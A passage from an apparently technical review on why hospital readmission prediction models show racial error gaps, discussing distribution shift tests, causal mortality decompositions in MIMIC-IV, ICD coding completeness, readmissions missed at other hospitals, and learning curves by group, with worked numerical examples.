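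Feng and colleagues tried this on a readmission model at a large safety-net hospital, which treats many poor or uninsured patients. They trained gradient-boosted trees on general patients and applied them to patients with heart failure, using 3,750 observations from each population. The features were four demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mostly because of covariate shift.

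A second stage of the method ranks individual variables. Nearly every variable differed between the two populations, so comparing their averages was little help. Most of the covariate shift came from two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

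Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, turned the same idea into a set of hypothesis tests called SHIFT. An analyst chooses the minimum subgroup size and accuracy loss that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup exceeds both limits because of a covariate shift and, separately, because of an outcome shift. If it finds one, it tests which variables could account for the loss.

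Their readmission model came from an academic hospital (7,468 observations) and lost 6.1 points of accuracy at a safety-net hospital (6,515 observations). In one subgroup, covering 41.8% of the second hospital's data, the loss was 15.4 points. SHIFT linked both kinds of shift to the number of emergency department encounters. The team then found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

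The apparent difference between the two hospitals' patients came partly from how a variable was defined. Admission type could create the same problem in studies of race, even within one hospital, if staff record similar visits as observation stays for one racial group and emergency admissions for another.

SHIFT lists a variable as possibly responsible if its test fails to reject that variable, so a small sample will leave many variables on the list. Both studies measured accuracy, which combines missed patients with false flags, so an audit of follow-up care would have to repeat the analysis for the false negative rate (FNR).

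### A causal split from intensive care

Plečko and colleagues studied why death rates differ between Black and White patients in intensive care, rather than auditing a model. Their study is relevant here because it is the most careful published attempt to separate age from admission route by race in MIMIC-IV. It covers 34,204 White and 4,640 Black patients.

The analysis began with a causal diagram, which shows which variables can affect others. Race is at one end and death in hospital is at the other. Age and sex are confounders, meaning they are associated with race but not necessarily caused by it. Chronic illness, diagnosis, severity of illness and whether the admission was elective are mediators. Race may affect these through people's circumstances, and they affect death. The difference that remains after accounting for all these variables is the "direct" effect of race, which includes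 every cause the diagram leaves out.

The team also analyzed more than a million patients in Australia, comparing Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients. In the table, a positive number means the path raises mortality among White or non-Indigenous patients relative to the other group.

| Path | Boston, points | Australia, points |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex (in Australia, also socioeconomic status) | +1.1 | +1.8 |
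| Illness and type of admission | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Direct | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Total difference | +0.8 | −0.4 |

In Boston, 7.7% of White patients died, compared with 6.9% of Black patients. Black patients' younger age lowered their mortality, but more chronic illness and fewer elective admissions raised it by a similar amount. The total difference in mortality has opposite signs in the two countries, even though the effect along each path has the same sign in both. A total close to zero would therefore be poor evidence that the groups were alike.

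Plečko and colleagues then looked at whether patients who left hospital alive later returned to intensive care. With age, illness and admission type held equal, Black patients were more likely to return. The pattern across age groups and admission types closely matched the pattern for lower mortality (correlation 0.81, 95% interval 0.58 to 1). This outcome includes only returns to the same hospital and differs from 30-day hospital readmission.

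These results depend on several assumptions, including overlap, which means the data must contain comparable Black and White patients at every combination of age, illness and admission type. The team tested this by removing up to 5% of patients with the most extreme odds of belonging to one group, and the mortality results barely changed.

The assumption that the diagram omits no important confounder is harder to defend, because MIMIC-IV has no direct measure of income or education. Plečko and colleagues argue that adding one would only strengthen the direct effect on mortality, since poverty should raise Black patients' death rate and theirs was already lower than expected. That argument does not apply to readmission, because poverty could raise readmissions too and might explain part of Black patients' higher return rate.

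The readmission analysis also leaves out patients who died in hospital. If Black patients were more likely to survive, some of the sickest survivors may be in their group, which could raise its readmission rate.

### Whether admission type explains a gap away

Race may still contribute to a gap that disappears when the analyst compares patients with the same admission type, because race may influence how patients come to hospital.

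In Australia, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after elective surgery. Plečko and colleagues think this is because people with poor access to primary care go without early treatment and arrive later as emergencies. Many of them have conditions that a family doctor could have managed, which would also explain why they survive more often than expected.

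The evidence for this is suggestive. Indigenous people's excess risk of returning to intensive care tended to be highest where their excess risk of admission was highest (correlation 0.88). But the team did not account for how common each disease is in the two populations. They could not repeat the calculation for Boston, because MIMIC-IV includes only people who came to the hospital.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same statistical shift can come from a different mix of illnesses, from barriers to care, or from a change in how staff measure something. In a hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and its developers reweight the data, which does not help because the cause is different monitoring equipment. Similarly, a decomposition by admission type can locate an error gap in emergency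 admissions without showing why one group has more of those admissions.

An evaluation should report the gap unadjusted, adjusted for age, and adjusted for both age and admission type. If the gap closes only once admission type is included, the model may treat similar patients alike, but people who could not get planned care also get worse predictions. The unadjusted gap still determines who goes without a follow-up call.

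Adjusting for age may also remove part of the same inequality. Plečko and colleagues treat age as a confounder, but they suggest that Black patients reach intensive care younger because of chronic illness or poor access to primary care.

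## Testing coding practice as an explanation

Matching patients on their diagnoses works only if a recorded diagnosis means the same thing in every racial group. Readmission models get much of their information about illness from ICD codes, and an uncoded illness enters the model as no illness. If coders record an illness less often in one group, the model will underestimate risk for some of that group's patients. Studies of other outcomes give this idea some support, but no published study has shown that coding causes a racial gap in a MIMIC-IV readmission model.

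### How an illness becomes a code

Before an illness appears in the data, a clinician has to diagnose it and write it in the notes, and a coder has to find it there and choose the matching ICD code. According to MIMIC, the coders work from signed notes. An illness can be missed at any step. For example, a patient who never had a blood test for diabetes may have no diagnosis for the coder to find.

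MIMIC's *The d_icd_diagnoses table* explains that coders assign the codes at the end of the stay. Doctors often finish their notes after the patient has left, so the final codes may not exist when a nurse needs a risk score. Adisa proposes showing clinicians a score at discharge, but two of the model's inputs, the number of diagnoses and the Charlson index, depend on codes. An audit that uses the final codes may therefore overstate the accuracy of the model a hospital could run.

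The problem is worse for outcomes that occur during the stay. Tan and colleagues predicted in-hospital death from diagnosis codes, some of which may describe the events that led to the death. For readmission, the main concern is whether the codes are available in time, because codes from a finished stay do not describe a later readmission.

One solution is to use only codes from earlier stays. But new patients have none, so the model would have more information about groups whose members are admitted more often.

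*Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (2026) tested whether a few codes are enough for prediction, using 50,000 emergency department encounters in New York. Despite the title, the outcome was a return to the emergency department. The best model had an AUROC of 0.560 with the first five diagnosis codes, the first five procedure codes and the Charlson index, and 0.570 with all the codes. Both results are close to guessing, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy a better model would lose with fewer codes. The study also used the order of the codes to stand in for when staff recorded them, although billing codes are usually listed by priority.

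### ICD-9, ICD-10 and the first ten codes

US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. Version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV therefore has nearly eight years of ICD-9 codes and about four years of ICD-10 codes, with a column that identifies which system each code belongs to. ICD-10 is generally more detailed. For example, it has separate codes for type 2 diabetes without complications and with high blood sugar.

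If each code is its own feature, the same illness becomes different features before and after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and the model has fewer examples of each. Published conversion tables can match old codes to new ones, though not always one to one. Najafi and colleagues linked codes from both systems to a shared list of diseases. They kept the codes that had no match, mostly for symptoms, administrative reasons and patients' circumstances, as 14,905 separate features.

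Adisa describes grouping ICD-10 codes into broader categories but does not mention a method for ICD-9 codes. If the program skipped ICD-9 codes, patients from the first eight years would seem to have no diagnoses in those categories. That could create a racial gap if one group had a larger share of its stays before the switch to ICD-10.

Najafi and colleagues also kept only the first ten diagnoses and first five procedures from each stay, to match an earlier study. In MIMIC-IV, each diagnosis has a sequence number that indicates its priority. *The diagnoses_icd table*, from the documentation for the older MIMIC-III, adds that this order affects how much the hospital is paid. The diagnoses after the tenth therefore have the lowest billing priority, but they may still matter for readmission and could easily include a code for homelessness.

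The ten-code limit removes more information about sicker patients. Suppose coders record diabetes for every patient who has it, but it falls outside the first ten codes for 10% of diabetic patients in a group with few other illnesses and 30% in a group with many. The model's input would then include diabetes for 90% of diabetic patients in the first group and 70% in the second, even though the coding was complete.

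### What a missing code means in each group

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have heart failure. Of the patients with heart failure, 40% return within 30 days, compared with 10% of the others. Coders record heart failure in 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, and never record it by mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 270 | 210 |
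| Readmitted, with the code | 108 | 84 |
| Patients without the code | 730 | 790 |
| Heart failure, but no code | 30 | 90 |
| Readmitted, without the code | 82 | 106 |
| Readmission rate without the code | 11.2% | 13.4% |

Both groups have 190 readmissions, but the absence of a code is less reassuring in group B. In general, the readmission rate among patients without the code is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)\,r_1 + (1-\pi)\,r_0}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

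where *π* is the share of patients with the illness, *s* is the share of cases that have a code, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the readmission rates with and without the illness.

A model trained on both groups using only this code would predict a 12.4% risk for everyone without the code, which is about one point too high for group A and one point too low for group B. If group A had four times as many patients as group B, the shared estimate would fall to 11.7%. The error would be 1.7 points in group B and 0.5 points in group A, because the larger group affects the estimate more.

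The difference in missed patients is large, even though these errors look small. If staff flag everyone with the code, they miss 43% of readmitted patients in group A and 56% in group B. PPV is 40% in both groups, and AUROC is 0.68 in group A and 0.64 in group B.

When the groups differ only in coding, the gap in this example is

$$FNR_B - FNR_A = (s_A - s_B) \times h$$

where *h* is the share of readmissions that come from patients with the illness. Here *h* is 120/190, or 63%, so a 20-point difference in coding produces a 12.6-point gap in FNR. Giving the model each patient's group would correct the average risks but leave this gap unchanged, because the model still could not identify the 90 uncoded heart failure patients in group B.

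A real readmission model would probably have a smaller gap. Many patients with heart failure take diuretics and have been in hospital before, so other features would supply some of the missing information. Uncoded cases may also be milder than coded ones, and so less likely to lead to readmission.

### Unequal records in a cancer study

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a similar problem in predicting colorectal cancer. It uses survey answers from 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and 31% White. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although a slightly higher share of Black participants developed it within ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%). Black participants were also less likely to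 know their family history.

Among White participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing colorectal cancer (95% interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so family history did not help predict the disease. A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to both groups and underestimated risk for Black participants overall. Adding race and letting the effect of family history differ by race raised the share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, but AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611.

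This is good evidence that the same field can predict an outcome differently in two racial groups, but weaker evidence that missing entries are the reason. If 8.4% of Black participants actually had a family history, about 2.7% of those without a recorded history would have one, which would raise their average risk by about 2%. That is far too little to reduce the odds ratio from 1.74 to 0.98. Incorrect answers or differences in screening could have had a larger effect.

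Zink and colleagues got similar results when they changed how they coded family history, and when they accounted for income, education and insurance. But among participants with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer that White participants had. Missing histories can explain little of that difference, so they probably explain little of the shift in who was ranked as high risk.

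The study used survey answers rather than ICD codes, and its outcome was cancer rather than readmission.

### Filling in missing problems

Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested what happens when a model gets more complete medical histories. They used 61,782 emergency department visits by Black and non-Hispanic White patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Their models predicted three outcomes: hospital admission, the need for an emergency procedure, and either death or admission to intensive care. One input was the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's conditions. An empty entry could mean that the patient did not have a condition or that nobody had recorded it.

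The team trained the models on the lists as they stood when patients arrived. They then tested each model twice, first with those lists and then with the lists from the end of the visit. The results for predicting admission, with patients flagged at a predicted risk of 20%, were:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, original lists | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| AUROC, updated lists | 0.830 | 0.799 |
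| FNR, original lists | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| FNR, updated lists | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| FPR, original lists | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| FPR, updated lists | 22.6% | 31.6% |

AUROC rose by almost the same amount for both groups. FNR fell slightly more for White patients, so the gap grew from 3.1 to 4.7 points, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. FPR rose by 5.2 points for White patients and 2.8 for Black patients, a significant difference. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing problems were unlikely to cause large racial gaps in this model.

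This method could not fill in conditions that were never recorded. At arrival, about 36% of visits in both groups had an empty problem list. By the end of the visit, this had fallen to 20% for White patients and 24% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen or go home from the emergency department, so staff had fewer chances to update their lists. If Black patients had more unrecorded conditions, the experiment would not capture them.

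The updated lists may also exaggerate the benefit. Patients who were admitted stayed longer, which gave staff more time to add problems, so a longer list was partly a sign of admission. The team got similar results when they repeated the analysis without updating sepsis or acute kidney injury, which often develop during a stay, but that check would not remove the effect of a longer stay on other entries.

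### Coders with identical notes

Coders themselves may also be a source of unequal coding. Torres, Hessler-Jones and colleagues (2019), in *An online experiment to assess bias in professional medical coding*, asked 586 professional coders to code notes from six patient visits. They randomly assigned coders to experiments on different patient characteristics. In the race experiment, the notes differed only in whether the patient was White or African American.

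The coders chose a billing level from 1 to 5 for each visit. The average racial differences ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 levels, and none was statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.25 to 0.45 levels, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also invited more than 130,000 people but few took part, and those who did may not be typical.

Torres and colleagues tested codes for the level of service, not ICD diagnosis codes, and they did not study readmission. Because every coder received complete notes, the experiment could not detect unequal coding that results when doctors test for or record an illness less often in one group. Doctors' testing and recording seem a more likely source of a racial difference than coders' choices.

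### Evidence from diabetes and readmission

*Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality on Identifying Patients* (Sood, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared five definitions of type 2 diabetes in the records of 207,813 Johns Hopkins patients. Only 23% of the patients met all five. One definition identified about 16% of its patients through drugs or test results, without a diagnosis code.

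The team then deleted diagnosis codes at random, in steps of 10%, and counted how many patients still met each definition. Once all the codes were gone, no patients met a definition that used only diagnosis codes, while some could still meet definitions that also used drugs and test results. The study did not test a readmission model, but its deletion method would be easy to adapt to one.

Sood and colleagues' later paper, *Measuring the Impact of Data Quality and Computable Phenotypes on Potential Racial Disparities* (2026), is closer to the question here. It cites the readmission audit by Wang and colleagues, but its outcome is health care use among people with type 2 diabetes, not 30-day readmission.

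*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) studied readmission using a public dataset of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. The team added features that marked missing values and gave some racial groups more weight in training. The largest difference between groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124. But error rates became less equal, with the equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when they are equal, falling from 0.444 to 0.291. Because the team made both changes together, the result does not isolate the effect of missing data. Marking missing values also would not reveal an uncoded illness, because an uncoded illness does not leave a blank field.

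### What the MIMIC-IV audits suggest

Najafi and colleagues' feature tests suggest that diagnosis codes add only a little to their model's overall accuracy. AUROC fell by 0.005 without the most specific disease categories and by 0.004 without the unmatched codes. They removed only one block at a time, so the remaining codes could have made up for some of the loss. They also did not report the changes by race.

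In their results, White patients unexpectedly had the lowest AUROC. Poorer coding should usually lower a group's AUROC, as it did for group B in the heart failure example, so if coding explains the gap, the model must have less useful codes for White patients. The ten-code limit is a possible reason. White patients are probably older on average, and older patients tend to have more diagnoses, so the limit may remove more of their codes. It might also contribute to the model's low AUROC in the oldest age groups.

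Adisa's model should be more sensitive to coding because it has no laboratory results to reveal uncoded illness. The number of diagnoses was its third most important feature. The nearly equal FNRs for Black and White patients therefore suggest that coding causes little disparity in this model, if Adisa's subgroup figures are correct and other differences do not hide the effect.

### Tests to run on MIMIC-IV

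A simple first test is to compare the number of codes per stay across racial groups, among patients of similar age, admission type and length of stay, with ICD-9 and ICD-10 stays kept separate. The share of stays with more than ten codes would show which groups the usual ten-code limit affects most. Fewer codes would not prove that a group's coding is worse, however, because its patients may have fewer illnesses.

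Laboratory results can help separate the two explanations. For diabetes, the analyst could select patients whose hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is at least 6.5%. For chronic kidney disease, they could require an estimated filtration rate below 60 on two tests at least 90 days apart. In each racial group, the share of these patients with a matching ICD code estimates *s*, and the FNR formula then gives a rough estimate of the expected gap.

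The kidney test should use the 2021 filtration formula, which does not include race. Older formulas gave Black patients higher filtration estimates from the same blood test, so fewer of them would qualify as having kidney disease. Laboratory evidence also misses untested patients, so the analyst should report testing rates by race. A group with less testing could appear to have complete coding because much of its disease is undiagnosed.

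The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 offers another test. The *icd_version* column separates stays before and after the switch more precisely than MIMIC-IV's three-year date ranges. An analyst could compare the racial gap in the two sets of stays, first with the original codes and then with both versions converted to the same categories. If the gap shrinks after conversion, the mixture of systems was probably part of the cause. Patients and treatments also changed over those 12 years, so a difference between the two periods is not enough to show that coding affected the gap.

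Retraining the model gives the most direct answer:

1. Train the model with the first ten diagnoses, then with all diagnoses.
2. Train it again without any codes. Remove the Charlson index and the number of diagnoses too, since both come from codes.
3. Set each version's threshold to flag the same share of patients, such as 25%, and calculate FNR by race.
4. Resample patients and calculate how much the FNR gap changes between versions, with a 95% interval.

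If the gap shrinks when the model has all the diagnosis codes, the ten-code limit contributed to the gap. The version without codes is harder to interpret, because removing them also discards accurate information that may be more useful for one group than another.

A deletion experiment based on Sood and colleagues' method avoids some of that problem. If laboratory evidence suggests that coders record an illness in 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, the analyst can randomly delete 22% of group A's codes for that illness to lower its recording rate to 70%. The analyst does this in the training, validation and test data, then retrains the model. If the racial gap narrows, unequal coding of that illness probably contributed to it. The experiment can help find the cause of a gap but is not a way to fix it, because deleting codes makes the model less accurate for group A.

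## Testing missed readmissions as an explanation

Incomplete records can distort the outcome as well as the inputs. MIMIC-IV covers one hospital, so a patient who leaves Beth Israel Deaconess and enters another Boston hospital a week later is labeled "not readmitted". If this happens more often in one racial group, an audit will misjudge the model's errors in that group, and a model trained on the labels may underestimate the group's risk. National data suggest that the rate of readmission to a different hospital differs modestly by race, but there seems to be no published figure by race for Beth Israel Deaconess.

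### How many patients return elsewhere

*Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* reports that 24% to 26% of 30-day readmissions in the United States in 2018–2020 were to a different hospital. The pattern was similar in Massachusetts, where 77.8% of readmitted patients returned to the same hospital in 2023, according to Worcester Business Journal's *CHIA* (2024). That share ranged from 50.6% to 83.2% among the Central Massachusetts hospitals the article lists, so an individual hospital's rate can differ widely from the state average.

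The best available figures by race are for older adults. In *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination*, 31.6% of readmissions were to a different hospital. Black patients made up 11.5% of those who returned to the same hospital and about 14% of those who went elsewhere. Based on these shares, about 31% of White patients' readmissions and 35% to 37% of Black patients' were to another hospital, so one hospital's records would include about 69% of White patients' readmissions and 64% of Black patients'.

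The difference could be reversed in Boston. *Association of distance between hospitals and volume of shared admissions* explains that patients may choose the closest hospital or a familiar one, or avoid one where they were unhappy with their care. Beth Israel Deaconess is a large referral hospital. If more of its White patients live far away, more of them may be readmitted to a hospital near home.

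When records miss more readmissions for one group than for another, they can show a difference between the groups that does not exist. *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* split 104 veterans' hospitals into two halves by how often their surgical patients were readmitted outside the veterans' system. In the system's own records, the readmission rate was 11.6% at hospitals with fewer outside readmissions and 9.7% at hospitals with more. Adding the outside readmissions raised the rates to 13.9% and 13.5%, which did not differ significantly.

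### What missing returns do to each measure

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 true readmissions and 300 flagged patients, 120 of whom are correctly flagged. The database records 90% of readmissions in group A and 70% in group B, and whether it records a readmission doesn't depend on the patient's score. In group B, it records 140 readmissions, 84 of them among flagged patients.

| | True value, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
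|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission rate | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 40% | 36% | 28% |
| FPR | 22.5% | 23.4% | 25.1% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.715 | 0.705 |

FNR is unchanged because the database misses the same share of flagged and unflagged returns. PPV falls most because every missed return among flagged patients is counted as a false alarm. A hospital that trusted these figures might conclude it was wasting more calls on group B and raise that group's threshold, although the model is equally accurate for both groups.

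Missed readmissions also distort measured calibration. A model that correctly predicted an average risk of 20% for both groups would seem to overstate risk by two percentage points in group A and six in group B.

At the national capture rates of 69% for White patients and 64% for Black patients, the same model's recorded PPV would be 27.6% and 25.6%, respectively. The FPR gap would be only about 0.4 percentage points.

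### When capture depends on the score

FNR is no longer safe if the database captures flagged patients' returns more or less often than unflagged patients'. With *f* for the share of flagged patients' returns that it captures and *u* for the share of unflagged patients',

$$\frac{FNR_{recorded}}{1-FNR_{recorded}} = \frac{FNR_{true}}{1-FNR_{true}} \times \frac{u}{f}$$

Group B's overall capture rate of 70% is compatible with very different results:

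| Flagged returns captured | Unflagged returns captured | Recorded FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 31.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 85% | 48.6% |

The top row is probably closest to MIMIC-IV. Adisa's model relies heavily on recent admissions, but the database counts only those at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who divide their care among several hospitals therefore have shorter records and lower scores than patients who always go there, and the database often misses their returns. The recorded FNR would then be too low, especially in a group whose members more often use several hospitals.

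Some evidence suggests that missed readmissions differ from captured ones. In *Care Fragmentation Following Hospitalization for Atrial Fibrillation in the United States*, patients who went to a different hospital were readmitted less often for heart failure and more often for strokes and related conditions than those who returned to the same one. Based on the study's counts, 27% of readmitted Medicaid patients went to a different hospital, compared with 21% of other readmitted patients. Among readmitted patients who had reached the first hospital by transfer, the figure was 53%.

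The true FNRs could therefore differ even though Adisa's recorded FNRs are nearly equal. Suppose that MIMIC-IV captured 70% of returns among flagged Black patients but only 57% among unflagged Black patients, and that the share captured among White patients did not vary with score. Black patients' true FNR would then be about five points higher than the recorded 38.7%, and the audit would not show it.

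Missed readmissions are a less likely reason for White patients' low AUROC in Najafi and colleagues' audit. If MIMIC-IV captured readmissions at the national rates, and capture was unrelated to the score, missed readmissions would lower Black patients' AUROC by about 0.01 more than White patients', so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. If the two groups' true AUROCs were equal and MIMIC-IV captured 78% of Black patients' readmissions, it would have to capture about 59% of White patients' to produce the whole gap.

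### What a model learns from these labels

Training a model on incomplete readmission labels can lead to unequal follow-up between groups. Suppose groups A and B have the same true readmission risk, and the model learns each group's recorded readmission rate exactly.

| True risk | Patients per group | True readmissions per group | Risk learned, group A | Risk learned, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
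| 40% | 200 | 80 | 36% | 28% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 27% | 21% |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 9% | 7% |

If staff flag everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or above, they flag 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B. The model misses 30% of readmitted patients in group A and 60% in group B. An auditor would find this gap in false negative rates, but would also find the model perfectly calibrated against the recorded outcomes and would probably conclude that group B was simply at lower risk.

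The effect is likely smaller than in the example. With capture rates of 69% for White patients and 64% for Black patients, and a threshold of 20%, a White patient would need a true risk of 29% to be flagged and a Black patient 31%.

A model can learn different risks for the two groups only if its inputs distinguish them, either through race (an input in both Adisa's model and Najafi and colleagues') or through related variables such as insurance. Without such inputs, a model trained on equal numbers from groups A and B would predict an average risk of 16% for each. It would seem to understate risk in group A and overstate it in group B. Recalibrating the model for each group to correct this apparent error would lower group B's scores and create the disparity that leaving out race had avoided.

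Sadhuka and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which nobody observes the outcomes of patients sent home early. A logistic regression that treated every unobserved outcome as negative had a calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.040 for a model that accounted for the missing outcomes. The simulation followed the second model's assumptions, which gave that model an advantage. It also needs data showing which outcomes are unobserved, and MIMIC-IV lacks this because any patient labelled "not readmitted" might have been readmitted to another hospital.

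### Use of care and need for care

Even a database covering every hospital in the country would miss people who needed hospital care and did not get it. Suppose 200 patients in each group become ill enough to need readmission, but only 190 in group A and 160 in group B go to hospital. The others may lack transport, worry about the bill or distrust the hospital. A model trained on the recorded readmissions would underestimate need in group B.

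The best-known case of this kind is the spending-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, explain that Black patients typically had lower costs because they were less likely to seek or receive care. The score therefore assigned Black patients the same risk as White patients who were less sick, which cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half.

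Such a score can predict cost accurately in both groups and still be wrong about illness, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not expose the bias.

The 2022 checklist applies the same reasoning to readmission. Two of its 11 questions separate the problems described here: whether the outcome is a suitable proxy for patients' needs, and whether it was measured similarly across groups. Wang, Landers and colleagues used the checklist to assess LACE, HOSPITAL and two other readmission models, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG system. They considered the outcome a potential concern in all four because readmission depends on insurance, access, local hospital resources and willingness to seek care. Overall, they found the most concerns in LACE and HOSPITAL and the fewest in HATRIX.

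Those ratings are judgments based on published papers and a hypothetical hospital. The team did not measure any model's errors by race, and no such results existed for these models at the time. Wang's later audit in Maryland and Florida reported some such results, but it still measured outcomes by recorded hospital use.

Poor access to care usually lowers spending, but it can raise or lower readmissions. One patient with worsening heart failure may stay home because of the cost, while another who cannot get a clinic appointment may end up in the emergency department and be readmitted. A group's readmission rate can therefore be higher than average and still understate its needs. Without a measure of illness, the direction of the bias is uncertain.

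### Which records could settle it

A recorded readmission rate of 14% could mean that 14% of patients returned to any hospital. It could also mean that 20% returned and the database captured 70% of them, or that 20% needed to return and only 14% did. All three would look the same in MIMIC-IV. Larger samples, reweighting and better confidence intervals would not distinguish them, because they all use the same labels.

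State discharge records could identify most returns to other hospitals. The Massachusetts Center for Health Information and Analysis (CHIA) counts unplanned readmissions to any acute care hospital in the state, whatever the patient's insurance. In CHIA's *Hospital-Wide Adult All-Payer Readmissions In Massachusetts* (2024), the 2023 rates were 17.3% for Black patients, 16.2% for White patients, 15.4% for Hispanic patients and 13.7% for Asian patients. The Black rate was about 7% higher than the White rate in relative terms, close to the 9% difference in Najafi and colleagues' cohort. This similarity is weak evidence that MIMIC-IV misses similar shares of readmissions for these two groups, though the populations and definitions differ. There is no such similarity for Hispanic patients, whose rate was lower than White patients' statewide but higher in MIMIC-IV.

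CHIA's measure excludes observation stays, which hospitals report in a separate file, and it also excludes readmissions to out-of-state hospitals. Wang and colleagues note that their own data also miss out-of-state readmissions, and warn that incomplete records are more likely to affect disadvantaged patients and those with fragmented care.

Insurance claims can be used to track patients across state lines, but each insurer covers only some patients. New England QIN-QIO (2017), a Medicare quality contractor, based its readmission reports on traditional Medicare alone. Insurers' summaries can also omit stays. In *Assessment of Completeness of Hospital Readmission Rates*, Medicare Advantage plans' quality reports left out 14% of the hospital stays that should have been eligible. The readmission rate was 23.6% after the omitted stays, compared with 11.5% after the included stays.

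Discharge records and claims would not identify people who needed care and never sought it. Death records, which MIMIC-IV already includes, would identify some of them. An auditor could compare 30-day death rates by race among patients with no recorded readmission and the same predicted risk. A higher rate in one group would suggest missed returns or unmet need. Linked discharge records would then show which of these patients had reached another hospital. Finding people who stayed at home and survived would probably require a survey or follow-up calls.

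Outside researchers cannot make these links because MIMIC-IV is de-identified. The hospital or the database's developers could make them before removing patients' identities, then release one extra column for admission to another hospital within 30 days. A simpler first step would be to obtain the hospital's overall capture rate. CHIA's hospital profiles cover readmissions to other hospitals, according to New England QIN-QIO's *CHIA's All-Payer Hospital Report* (2017).

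Until linked data exist, an auditor can repeat the analysis without patients who arrived by transfer, since they seem especially likely to return to a different hospital. The auditor can also recalculate FNR under several plausible values of *u*/*f* for each racial group. If a small difference in that ratio would reverse the gap, the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher FNR.

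## Testing small training samples as an explanation

Outside researchers can use MIMIC-IV to test whether a racial gap comes from too little training data, although they cannot use it to recover missed readmissions. Adisa's training set had about 196,000 stays by White patients and 43,000 by Black patients. Training reduces a model's total error, so patterns that help the larger group count for more. The model also has fewer examples of patterns specific to the smaller group. If this causes a gap, adding records from the smaller group should shrink it.

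In published readmission results, smaller racial groups often have a higher AUROC than White patients, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, that models predict worse for groups with fewer training records. Apparently nobody has published a test that trains readmission models on increasing numbers of MIMIC-IV records and tracks each racial group's errors.

### Bias, variance and noise

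*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error rate into three parts. The split uses a hypothetical majority vote for each patient among many models of the same kind, each trained on a new sample of the same size.

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Bias is the error that arises when the majority vote differs from that best prediction. Variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the majority vote. For groups A and B, with *N*, *B* and *V* for the three parts,

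$$E_A - E_B = (N_A - N_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B)$$

Suppose a model misses 45% of readmitted patients in a small group and 40% in a large one. If noise accounts for 33 points and bias for 4 in both groups, while variance accounts for 8 points in the small group and 3 in the large one, the whole gap comes from variance, and more training records could remove it. If variance is instead 3 points in both groups, and noise is 38 points in the small group and 33 in the large one, the whole gap comes from noise, and more records would not change it.

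More training data mainly reduces variance. Reducing noise requires new inputs, such as whether the patient has help at home. Bias depends on the type of model. A logistic regression that assumes a straight-line effect of age will fit a curved effect badly no matter how many records it has, while a more flexible model can use extra records to fit the curve.

The split works for FNR, FPR and overall error, but not for AUROC. Variance can lower a group's error, because a model that departs from the majority vote is right when the majority vote is wrong. For readmission, the "best possible prediction" should mean flagging every patient whose true risk reaches the hospital's threshold. The usual definition flags only patients with a risk above 50%, and few discharged patients have a risk that high. The algebra is the same under either definition.

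Variance is the easiest part of the error to estimate. An analyst can retrain the model on 50 resamples of the training patients, count how often each readmitted test patient's flag differs from the majority vote of the 50 models, and average these rates by race. Noise and bias are hard to separate because nobody knows a patient's true risk.

### Drawing a learning curve for each group

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training records. For readmission, the steps are:

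1. Set aside a fifth of the patients as a fixed test set.
2. From the rest, draw random samples of patients in increasing sizes, such as 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%.
3. Tune and train the model on each sample, and set the threshold to flag the same share of patients each time.
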